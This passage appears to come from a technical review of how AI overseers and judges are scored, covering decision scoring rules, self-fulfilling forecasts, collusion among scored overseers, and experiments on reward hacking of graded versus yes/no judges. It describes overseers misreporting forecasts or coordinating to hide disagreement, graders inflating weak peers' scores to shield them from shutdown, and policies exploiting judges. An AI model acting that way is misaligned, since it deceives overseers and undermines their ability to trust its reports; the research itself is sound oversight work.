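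Their remedy is to let copies of the model add information one after another until none expects to gain by adding more. The reader then scores each contribution using the full record. With the final probability at 0.2, moving the reader from 0.1 to 0.4 was harmful and scores −0.05, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.2 scores +0.09. The first copy therefore has no incentive to offer the half-truth. In equilibrium, it makes a contribution that no later copy can gain by undermining, and the others add nothing.

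This generalizes Hubinger's proposal to decisions other than yes/no forecasts, and it also elicits what survives argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a case where it fails. A true and useful fact has a cheap, misleading rebuttal that would cost 100 units to answer. The first copy predicts that it would lose the exchange, so it doesn't report the fact. The loss in such cases might be bounded by the cost of defending the truth, but they leave the proof to future work. They built a working server for a related information market but didn't train a model with this reward.

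### When a forecast decides which plan goes ahead

Even if the developer observes an outcome, the overseer's forecasts may have determined which one. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.1. An overseer forecasts each plan's probability of success, the developer tries the plan with the higher forecast, and only that forecast gets a Brier score.

If the overseer is honest, the developer tries plan A, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it rates plan A at 0.05 and plan B at 0.1, the developer tries plan B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The overseer does better by underrating the better plan, because plan B's failure is easy to predict. Its false forecast for plan A is never scored because the developer doesn't try that plan. The logarithmic score has the same problem, with expected losses of 0.69 and 0.33.

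Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when the developer always follows the best forecast, this is unavoidable for symmetric scoring rules, which treat success and failure alike. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) covers their result and the main fixes, each of which has a drawback.

The developer can use the RLCR reward, which is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus the Brier loss. The expected reward is 0.25 for plan A and 0.01 for plan B, so the overseer recommends plan A and reports 0.5.

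*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every proper rule for recommendations works like a sale of shares in the project. Each share pays in proportion to how well the project turns out, and the price rises as the overseer buys more. The overseer buys until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, so its purchases reveal its estimate. Owning shares also gives it a reason to recommend the best plan.

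Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended plan's expected value. If a plan can only succeed or fail, its expected value amounts to its probability of success. But if the plan could also delete a database, the developer can't use the rule to elicit the probability of that, because any reward for predicting particular outcomes would favor predictable plans. The developer also learns nothing reliable about the rejected plans. If several overseers take part, none can be allowed to bet against the project, because an overseer that did could profit by recommending a plan that fails.

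Chen, Kash and Ruberry showed that strictly honest forecasts for every plan require every plan to have some chance of going ahead. If the developer tries the higher-rated plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, and divides each score by the chance of trying that plan, an honest overseer's expected loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Rating plan A at 0.05 raises the expected loss to 0.54.

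The arithmetic is the same as for audits, but here the developer sometimes has to carry out a plan it believes is worse, which lowers the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.46. Trying the worse plan only 1% of the time would keep that chance at 0.496, but the scores for those trials would be multiplied by 100. A developer can't reasonably try the worse plan if it is a command that might destroy data.

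**A developer can score two overseers against each other.** *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) bases each overseer's score on how much better its forecast was than the others'. Plan A's unpredictability affects both scores equally and cancels out. The developer chooses the plan with the highest forecast from any overseer. If one overseer gives plan A a falsely low probability while the other honestly gives it 0.5, the developer still tries plan A, and the dishonest overseer expects to lose by 0.20. In equilibrium, the developer picks the best plan and gets honest forecasts for it.

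This requires two overseers that have the same information and don't cooperate. A developer could also divide the work between two overseers, rewarding one for the success of the plan it recommends and scoring the other's forecast for that plan. The second can't influence which plan goes ahead, so it can safely forecast every possible outcome.

Even honest forecasts help only if the developer asks about the right outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives an example of two actions with 0.70 and 0.75 chances of at least meeting a target. The second looks better on that measure, but when the expert separates minor from major failures, its probability of a major failure is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the first.

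### An overseer with a stake in the verdict

In the plan example, the overseer cared only about its score. An overseer may also favor a particular verdict, as the graders did when they inflated weak peers' scores to protect them from shutdown. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) introduced scoring rules for experts who care about the decision. If approval is worth a known amount to the overseer, the developer can deduct that amount from its score whenever the overseer approves.

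Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what a developer can do without such a deduction. Their agent reports the probability that its own proposed action will succeed. It earns a proper score and also gains from approval. Suppose approval is worth as much to the agent as a 0.04 reduction in Brier loss, and the developer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.6 chance of success. If the developer approves every report of 0.6 or more, an agent whose true probability is 0.45 will report 0.6, because the lie raises its expected Brier loss by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, which is less than the 0.04 it gains from approval.

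The solution is to raise the bar to 0.8. Claiming 0.8 lowers the expected score of an agent at 0.6 by $0.2^2 = 0.04$, which equals the value it places on approval, and lowers it by more for any agent below 0.6. The developer therefore approves the right actions, but every agent between 0.6 and 0.8 reports exactly 0.8, so the reports no longer work as probabilities. The developer also has to know how much the agent values approval. If that value were more than $0.4^2 = 0.16$, some agents below 0.6 would gain even by claiming certainty, so no bar would be high enough.

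### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can affect an outcome even when no formal decision rule uses it. If an overseer publicly gives a project a high chance of success, more people may join it and make success more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses $f(r)$ for the probability of the event once the overseer has reported $r$. An honest report is a fixed point, where $f(r) = r$.

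Suppose $f(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r$. The only honest report is 0.8, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the overseer reports 0.95, the true probability becomes 0.8375. The report is now wrong by more than 0.11, but the expected loss falls to 0.149, because the outcome has become easier to predict. With the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$r - f(r) = f'(r)\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

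for any best report strictly between 0 and 1. The error is the strength of the report's influence multiplied by its distance from 0.5. If reports tend to fulfil themselves, the overseer exaggerates. If a warning makes people prevent the predicted failure, $f'$ is negative and the report moves toward 0.5 instead.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, has situations in which the only honest report isn't the best one, and that under fairly mild assumptions this almost always happens. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. The simulations assumed simple linear influence, so they provide little evidence of how large the error would be in practice.

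For yes/no events, a specially shaped scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, if the report's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But the incentive to be accurate then varies enormously across the probability scale, so an overseer trained with such a rule might become very accurate near 2/3 and inaccurate near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error.

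Changing the training works better than changing the scoring rule. The developer can hold the observed outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecasts to fit them, then collect new outcomes and repeat. In the example, forecasts that start at 0.5 move to 0.725, 0.781 and 0.795, approaching the honest forecast of 0.8. Because the outcomes are fixed during each update, the overseer gets no reward for influencing them, whereas reinforcement learning on the final score would reward that influence.

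Honest forecasts can still do harm. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. Predictions of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once readers had reacted to them. An expert that maximized its Brier score would prefer either 0.1 or 0.9 to 0.6, because the outcome would be easier to predict. Repeated updating would move a forecast that starts at 0.5 down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 up to 0.9. The AI could therefore settle on a forecast that makes a run likely, when a prediction of 0.1 would have been just as accurate and better for the bank.

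*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of this kind and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

### When scored overseers coordinate

Proper scoring rules also assume that each overseer acts alone. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, show that forecasters who disagree can gain by coordinating. Suppose one overseer gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. Their combined Brier losses are:

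| Reports | If the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 (honest) | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The overseers gain 0.18 whatever the truth is. Chun and Shachter prove that every strictly proper rule for yes/no claims allows such a guaranteed gain. To secure it, the overseers report the average of their probabilities under the Brier score, or the average of their log-odds under the logarithmic score. An intermediary that collects forecasts could profit in the same way without knowing anything about the claim, and the forecasters might not notice.

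The developer sees two overseers agreeing on 0.5 and misses the disagreement that would have called for a closer look. The damage would be worse if the developer automatically accepted unanimous answers. For example, overseers with credences of 0.7 and 0.99 could both report 0.845, hiding the first overseer's doubts.

A coalition can profit similarly in a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, if outsiders trade before each of its members. In a market where the participants' payments sum to zero, the coalition's profit comes from the outsiders. That profit is largest when members hold half of all the wagers, and it falls to zero when everyone belongs to the coalition.

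Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper mechanism is immune to coordination, but left the question open. They note that coordination does no harm when the developer uses a Brier-type rule and needs only the average forecast. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, average 0.5 with or without coordination.

Otherwise the developer has to keep the overseers from sharing the gains. By its own estimate, the overseer at 0.2 expects a loss of 0.16 if it reports honestly and 0.25 if it reports 0.5, so it has reason to join the arrangement only if it also benefits from the other's improvement. The developer can remove that benefit by training each overseer only on its own score and not letting it see the others' reports first. Rewarding several copies of a model for their total score makes them a coalition, since each copy then benefits when another's score improves.

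Zero-sum scoring prevents a coalition of all the overseers from gaining by colluding, but gives them no reason to be honest. Two overseers that want plan B could both understate plan A's chances and still score zero each. More audits wouldn't deter overseers that share a Brier score, because their coordinated reports score better whatever the audit finds.

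## Experiments comparing graded and yes/no rewards

An overseer that reports its credences honestly still makes mistakes, and a policy in training can exploit them. There are plausible arguments that this is easier when the reward is the credence itself, and others that it is easier when the reward is a yes/no verdict. Very few experiments have trained policies on the same overseer's opinion in both forms, and their results conflict.

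### Why the format could matter

A graded reward gives different scores to almost any two outputs. If a judge gives one broken program a 0.2 probability of working and another 0.3, training favors the second, which may be closer to working. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, compares a graded reward to a ramp and a yes/no reward to two plateaus with a cliff between them. It recommends graded rewards but warns that a policy can game one that only approximates the goal.

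Yes/no rewards often give a policy the same score for every attempt at a task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a programming task fails its tests, the policy learns nothing from that task, even if some attempts involved much better debugging than others. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small model wrote four answers to each question. A yes/no check against the right answer gave all four the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups, depending on the subject. With a graded reward from a stronger model, this happened in at most 1.1% of groups.

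Some of that extra signal is real. When all four programs in a group failed, the graded reward still favored the program that passed more of the individual tests in 61.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Partial credit therefore helped, but it often went to the wrong program.

A ramp also slopes along the judge's biases. Suppose polished prose adds 0.02 to a judge's credence whatever the content. With a graded reward, polish pays 0.02 on nearly every output. With a yes/no reward and a threshold of 0.5, polish pays only on outputs that would otherwise have scored between 0.48 and 0.50, but there it pays a full point. The average incentive therefore depends on how many outputs are near the threshold:

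| Where the credences are | Average gain from polish, graded | Average gain from polish, yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all above 0.9 | about 0.02 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | about 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% of them between 0.48 and 0.50 | about 0.02 | 0.10 |

A threshold protects against a small bias in the judge only when few outputs score near the threshold. In a hard task where the judge is often unsure, the same bias could increase the reward more with yes/no rewards than with graded ones.

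The protection also depends on how the judge produces its verdict. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines two rewards from a single verifier, one a sampled 0 or 1 and the other the probability of sampling a 1. If that probability is 0.7, the average reward is 0.7 in both cases. Sampling applies no threshold, so the average verdict shifts with the judge's biases exactly as the probability does, though individual verdicts are noisier.

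### What GRPO does to small differences

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out, the result, called the answer's advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

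Suppose a judge gives seven of eight answers a credence of 0.97 and the other 0.99. The mean is 0.9725 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066, so after normalization the best answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. Now suppose seven answers fail and one passes, with rewards of 0 and 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives the same advantages. The policy therefore learns as much from a difference of 0.02, which could come from tone, as from the difference between failure and success. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the small difference, because all eight answers in the first group would pass. If the verdicts were instead sampled from the credences, all eight would pass only about 80% of the time.

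This magnification comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, not from probabilities as such. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits that division, so the best answer's advantage is 0.0175 in the first group and 0.875 in the second, 50 times as large. If graded rewards prove easy to exploit in an experiment with ordinary GRPO, the result might therefore be different with Dr. GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer has the same reward.

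### One safety judge, two forms of reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop giving harmful answers and varied only the form of the reward between runs. For each response to a harmful prompt, Jev, the typed decision model, gave a probability $p$ that the response was harmful. In the probability runs, the reward was $1-p$. In the yes/no runs, it was 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training data. For the other prompts, both kinds of run based the reward on Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

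The policies were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every step.

Lee and colleagues were most interested in confident misses, because a system that escalates only uncertain cases never sends these to a stronger judge. They counted a response as a confident miss if Jev gave it a probability of harm below 0.07 but a second model, Qwen3Guard, labelled it unsafe. They used Qwen3Guard only to measure the results, so it never influenced the reward. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful and never confidently flagged a harmless one, although its expected calibration error on the same data was only 0.014.

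The probability runs did better than the yes/no runs, even though the probability reward looks riskier. The probability reward is 0.97 for a response with $p = 0.03$ and 0.70 for one with $p = 0.30$, while the yes/no reward is 1 for both. The probability reward therefore pushes harmful responses harder toward the region where Jev is confidently wrong. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in the main Llama runs, as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts.

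| Reward | Harmful responses | Confident misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

Confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. These runs include four with Qwen, three with Llama under stronger or weaker training pressure, and some with an added reward for helpfulness. In the two yes/no runs, confident misses increased by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and both increases were statistically significant.

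Under both the probability and yes/no rewards, harm that Jev could detect fell faster than harm it couldn't, so Jev confidently passed a growing share of the harmful responses that remained. That share rose from 14% to 18% and from 13% to 32% in the two main probability runs, and from 14% to 24% and from 10% to 30% in the yes/no runs. The rewards differed most clearly in how much harm they removed overall, which was about 71% in each of the two probability runs but only 4% and 36% in the yes/no runs.

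The yes/no reward may have failed largely because the policy learned too little from it. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight responses got the same yes/no reward. With the probability reward, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups, probably because Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and eight plain refusals often get the same probability. But weak learning can't be the whole explanation, because the number of confident misses rose, and it would have stayed the same if the policy had learned nothing.

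An outside benchmark would not have revealed the problem. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the original Llama model complied 28.7% of the time. After training, compliance fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in the probability runs and to 16.3% and 16.7% in the yes/no runs, so both rewards appeared to work. Results also varied within a single run. Compliance in the second probability run rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300, a larger change than most of the differences between the two rewards.

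Both rewards made the model's ordinary answers worse. Another model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 23% and 34% of comparisons for the probability runs, and in 28% and 34% for the yes/no runs. When Lee and colleagues added Jev's helpfulness rating to the reward on harmless prompts, these figures rose to 59% and 53%, and HarmBench compliance fell to 1.7% and 3.3%.

### Reasons for caution about the safety result

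The comparison rests on two yes/no runs, both with Llama. Lee and colleagues never tried the yes/no version of Jev's reward on Qwen, but they did train both policies on yes/no verdicts from a different judge, gpt-4o-mini. With that judge, confident misses rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, though none of the four changes was significant. The harm from yes/no rewards could therefore be specific to Llama. In addition, the yes/no reward failed on a criterion that was not fixed before the experiment.

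The size of the increase depends on the reference model used to measure it. With a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, confident misses also rose after yes/no training, but by less, from 1.42% to 1.98% in one run and from 1.49% to 2.16% in the other. With Qwen3Guard, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on all other prompts. The researchers looked for this split after seeing the results, and the early part of each run contained fewer than 60 medical and mental-health prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, the change on those prompts was not significant.

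Human annotators found far fewer confident misses than either model did. Two annotators read 200 responses from late in training, including 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60. The annotators often disagreed, and they never both considered a confident miss harmful. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference models overstate the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. All 200 responses came from probability runs, so nobody has checked the yes/no runs by hand. If Qwen3Guard overstates the number by the same factor in those runs, the true increase would be about 0.2 points instead of 1.5 to 1.7.

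The probability reward also did worse with another judge. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and again used one minus the probability of harm as the reward. Confident misses did not change by Qwen3Guard's labels. By gpt-oss's labels, they rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of these responses opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 unsafe, so a developer relying on it alone would have missed the change. Without a yes/no WildGuard run, it remains unclear whether a threshold would have helped.

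Stronger judges wouldn't have caught many of these errors either. Jev confidently passed ten responses that humans labeled harmful. Shown the same ten, gpt-4o-mini caught none, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

### A yes/no reward for factual accuracy

Chen and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained models to make fewer factual errors. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training with each reward. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher in the last two. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on ordinary requests, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

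| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of correct claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Yes/no | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The yes/no reward gave the best accuracy and the fewest side effects. The policy trained on the share of correct claims also became more accurate, but its answers got noticeably worse because it learned to write vague statements that were easy to get right and to add correct claims nobody had asked for. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar pattern. Its rate of false claims was 37.7% with the yes/no reward and 46.9% with the share of correct claims, and its AlpacaEval scores were 43.0 and 38.4 respectively.

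These rewards differed in more than format, and neither of the graded rewards was a credence. The share of correct claims was calculated by checking each claim separately, and it fell when the documents didn't mention a claim. Under the yes/no reward, only a contradiction counted as an error, so missing documents didn't hurt the policy.

The wording of the yes/no question also explains much of the improvement on short answers. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned the full reward. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. Using the credence that a response contains no error as the reward would have given "I don't know" an equally high reward.

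The yes/no reward could also be hacked. When Chen and colleagues used too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy earned reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty fixed this. Shorter answers weren't always a bad sign, though. In biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

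Two smaller experiments in the same study come closer to isolating the effect of the reward's format. In one, Chen and colleagues turned the share of correct claims into a yes/no reward with a threshold of 0.5. The policy's answers still got worse, so adding a threshold didn't fix a reward that measured the wrong thing. In the other, they kept the checking model and the retrieved documents from the successful yes/no reward, but had the model write a number from 0 to 10. The prompt defined 0 to 2 as very confident that there was an error, 5 as uncertain, and 8 to 10 as very confident that there was none. This number is close to a credence, and the policy exploited the checking model's bias toward certain writing styles.

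That second experiment is the strongest evidence against graded rewards, because it kept the question, the judge and the evidence nearly the same. However, Chen and colleagues show its results only as a point on a graph. The scale also didn't measure only confidence. The prompt assigned 0 to 2 for several clear contradictions and 3 to 4 for a single one, although one clear contradiction is enough to be certain that a response contains an error. And if most responses received an 8 or a 9, GRPO would have turned one-point differences caused by style into advantages as large as those from much wider score gaps.

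Differences in calibration might explain why the two studies disagree. Jev's developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities, while Chen and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model for a rating without calibrating it. WildGuard, whose probabilities caused problems when used as a reward, had a calibration error of 0.056, compared with 0.014 for Jev. But these are only three judges on two different tasks, and a judge that is well calibrated on a fixed test set may not stay that way once a policy starts changing what the judge sees.

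### Four rewards from the same judgment

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) reports a pilot experiment comparing four ways of turning one judgment into a reward. A strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read answers by a much weaker one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and estimated the probability $p$ that it had written each answer itself. The weaker model's reward depended only on $p$. The strong model's own answers are usually right, so the weaker model usually has to answer correctly to pass as the strong one.

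The table shows how many percentage points the weaker model's accuracy improved on about 300 new problems in each subject.

| Reward | School mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln p$ | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Log-odds of $p$ | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| $p$ | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| 1 if $p > 0.5$, otherwise 0 | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The yes/no reward had the lowest average gain, but it beat the plain probability on programming. The average gains have standard errors of about 2 points, and each reward had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gap between the plain probability and the yes/no reward could easily be due to chance. Only the 6-point advantage of $\ln p$ over the yes/no reward looks convincing.

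GRPO's arithmetic suggests why the logarithm could matter. Suppose four answers get probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.60. Their advantages under three of the rewards would be:

| Reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| $p$ | −0.63 | −0.59 | −0.51 | +1.73 |
| $\ln p$ | −0.99 | −0.55 | −0.10 | +1.64 |

Using the plain probability as the reward gives the three weak answers almost the same score, as a yes/no verdict would. Using its logarithm separates them clearly, because a doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the reward as much as a doubling from 0.3 to 0.6. This helps if the judge's small probabilities are informative, but it magnifies the noise if they are mostly noise.

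The pilot measured how much the policy learned, but not how much it exploited the judge. It also used the probability that the judge had written an answer, which isn't a credence that the answer is correct. In the longer experiments with $\ln p$, each of 12 runs went through its questions twice. The judge's average probability was higher the second time in all 12 runs, but accuracy fell in two of them, by 3.9 points in one case. In the runs on database queries, the average probability for incorrect answers rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49. The longer experiments didn't include the yes/no version of this reward.

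The experiments did include a reward based on a real credence. The strong model judged, without an answer key, the probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. Other runs used a yes/no check against the answer key. The credence reward did about as well as the yes/no check on commonsense questions (71.7% compared with 69.0%) and a little worse on mathematics (68.9% compared with 71.9%) and programming (45.7% compared with 47.0%). So a credence from a strong judge can be nearly as useful as an answer key, at least for training a weak policy.

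Both rewards also had failures. In one of the three runs on database queries, the policy trained on credences began surrounding its queries with explanations. The final test rejected this format, so the policy scored 0%, but the judge still gave most of these responses a credence above 0.5. With the yes/no check, the policy in two of the three runs on commonsense questions ended up answering with a single letter and no reasoning. In one of these runs, 87% to 98% of groups then had four equal rewards, which left the policy with almost no signal to restore its reasoning.

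### Reward hacking in both formats

Other experiments show what makes judges exploitable, though none compares graded with yes/no rewards. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a graded rubric score, and visible hacking began after 68 to 478 training steps, depending mostly on whether the biased feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. On instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 when the bias rewarded certain words that were slightly more common in good answers. When it rewarded self-praise, which was much more common in bad answers, hacking didn't begin until step 478.

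One likely reason is that when good answers happen to contain the favored words, rewarding those answers makes the words more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. A yes/no reward for good answers would have the same effect. The planted bonus was itself all-or-nothing, so the experiment doesn't test the worry about tiny slopes in a judge's credence.

Showing a judge the right answer may not be enough to prevent hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge saw the correct answer to each school mathematics problem and scored responses from 1 to 5. The policy's score rose sharply while its accuracy on new problems peaked early. A penalty for drifting from the original model controlled the hacking, as it did for Chen and colleagues' yes/no reward. So did a penalty that steers training away from regions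 where the reward changes steeply. With the second penalty, training with a weaker judge worked as well as training with a stronger judge without it. Restraining the policy may therefore matter as much as choosing between credences and verdicts.

Attackers can also target the credences themselves. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial changes to an input can substantially shift the confidence a model states.

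Yes/no judges have the simpler weakness of sometimes accepting answers that contain no solution at all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a yes/no judge as the only source of reward. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. To predict which flaw it would exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied two numbers they had measured before training, how often the policy produced a given kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. Suppose 2% of responses are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of them. With 256 responses per step, the policy gets about three undeserved rewards at each step:

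$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 \approx 3.1$$

The kind of answer with the highest product was the first to take over in all 12 runs. Predictions based on the judge's error rate alone would have been right in only six. Auditing only the judge can therefore miss the most important flaw, because a policy has to come across a flaw by chance before it can exploit it.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. If a share $q$ of the answers in a group passes, each passing answer has a GRPO advantage of

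$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about one response in five on hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of around 2. On easy problems they accepted about two in three, which gave an advantage of around 0.7. If a worthless answer is accepted on a hard problem, it may be the only one accepted in its group, in which case it gets the full advantage of 2.65. The flatness of a yes/no reward protects against small differences in tone, but not against rewarding a worthless answer that the judge accepts.

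These runs don't show how often exploitation happens in practice, because Lyu and colleagues deliberately taught the policy to produce occasional worthless answers before training began. In three control runs without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. It is also unclear what would have happened if the judge had given credences instead of verdicts. A judge that accepts a worthless answer might give it a credence of 0.55, which would earn less than a good solution at 0.95. But a graded reward can also reinforce worthless answers that the judge rejects, if the judge gives them higher credences than honest failed attempts.

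The format also affects whether a developer notices a problem. If a judge's typical credence in a policy's outputs falls from 0.95 to 0.60 during training, the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 is still "yes". *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) studies this for rubrics, where a judge gives a yes/no verdict on each of several criteria. Two policies of different quality can receive identical patterns of verdicts. Adding a third grade between pass and fail reveals some of these changes, and a developer who trains on verdicts can still record the credences behind them. But one kind of drift is invisible even in continuous scores, because the scores still look just like those of a reference policy. Detecting it takes evidence from outside the judge, such as trusted labels.
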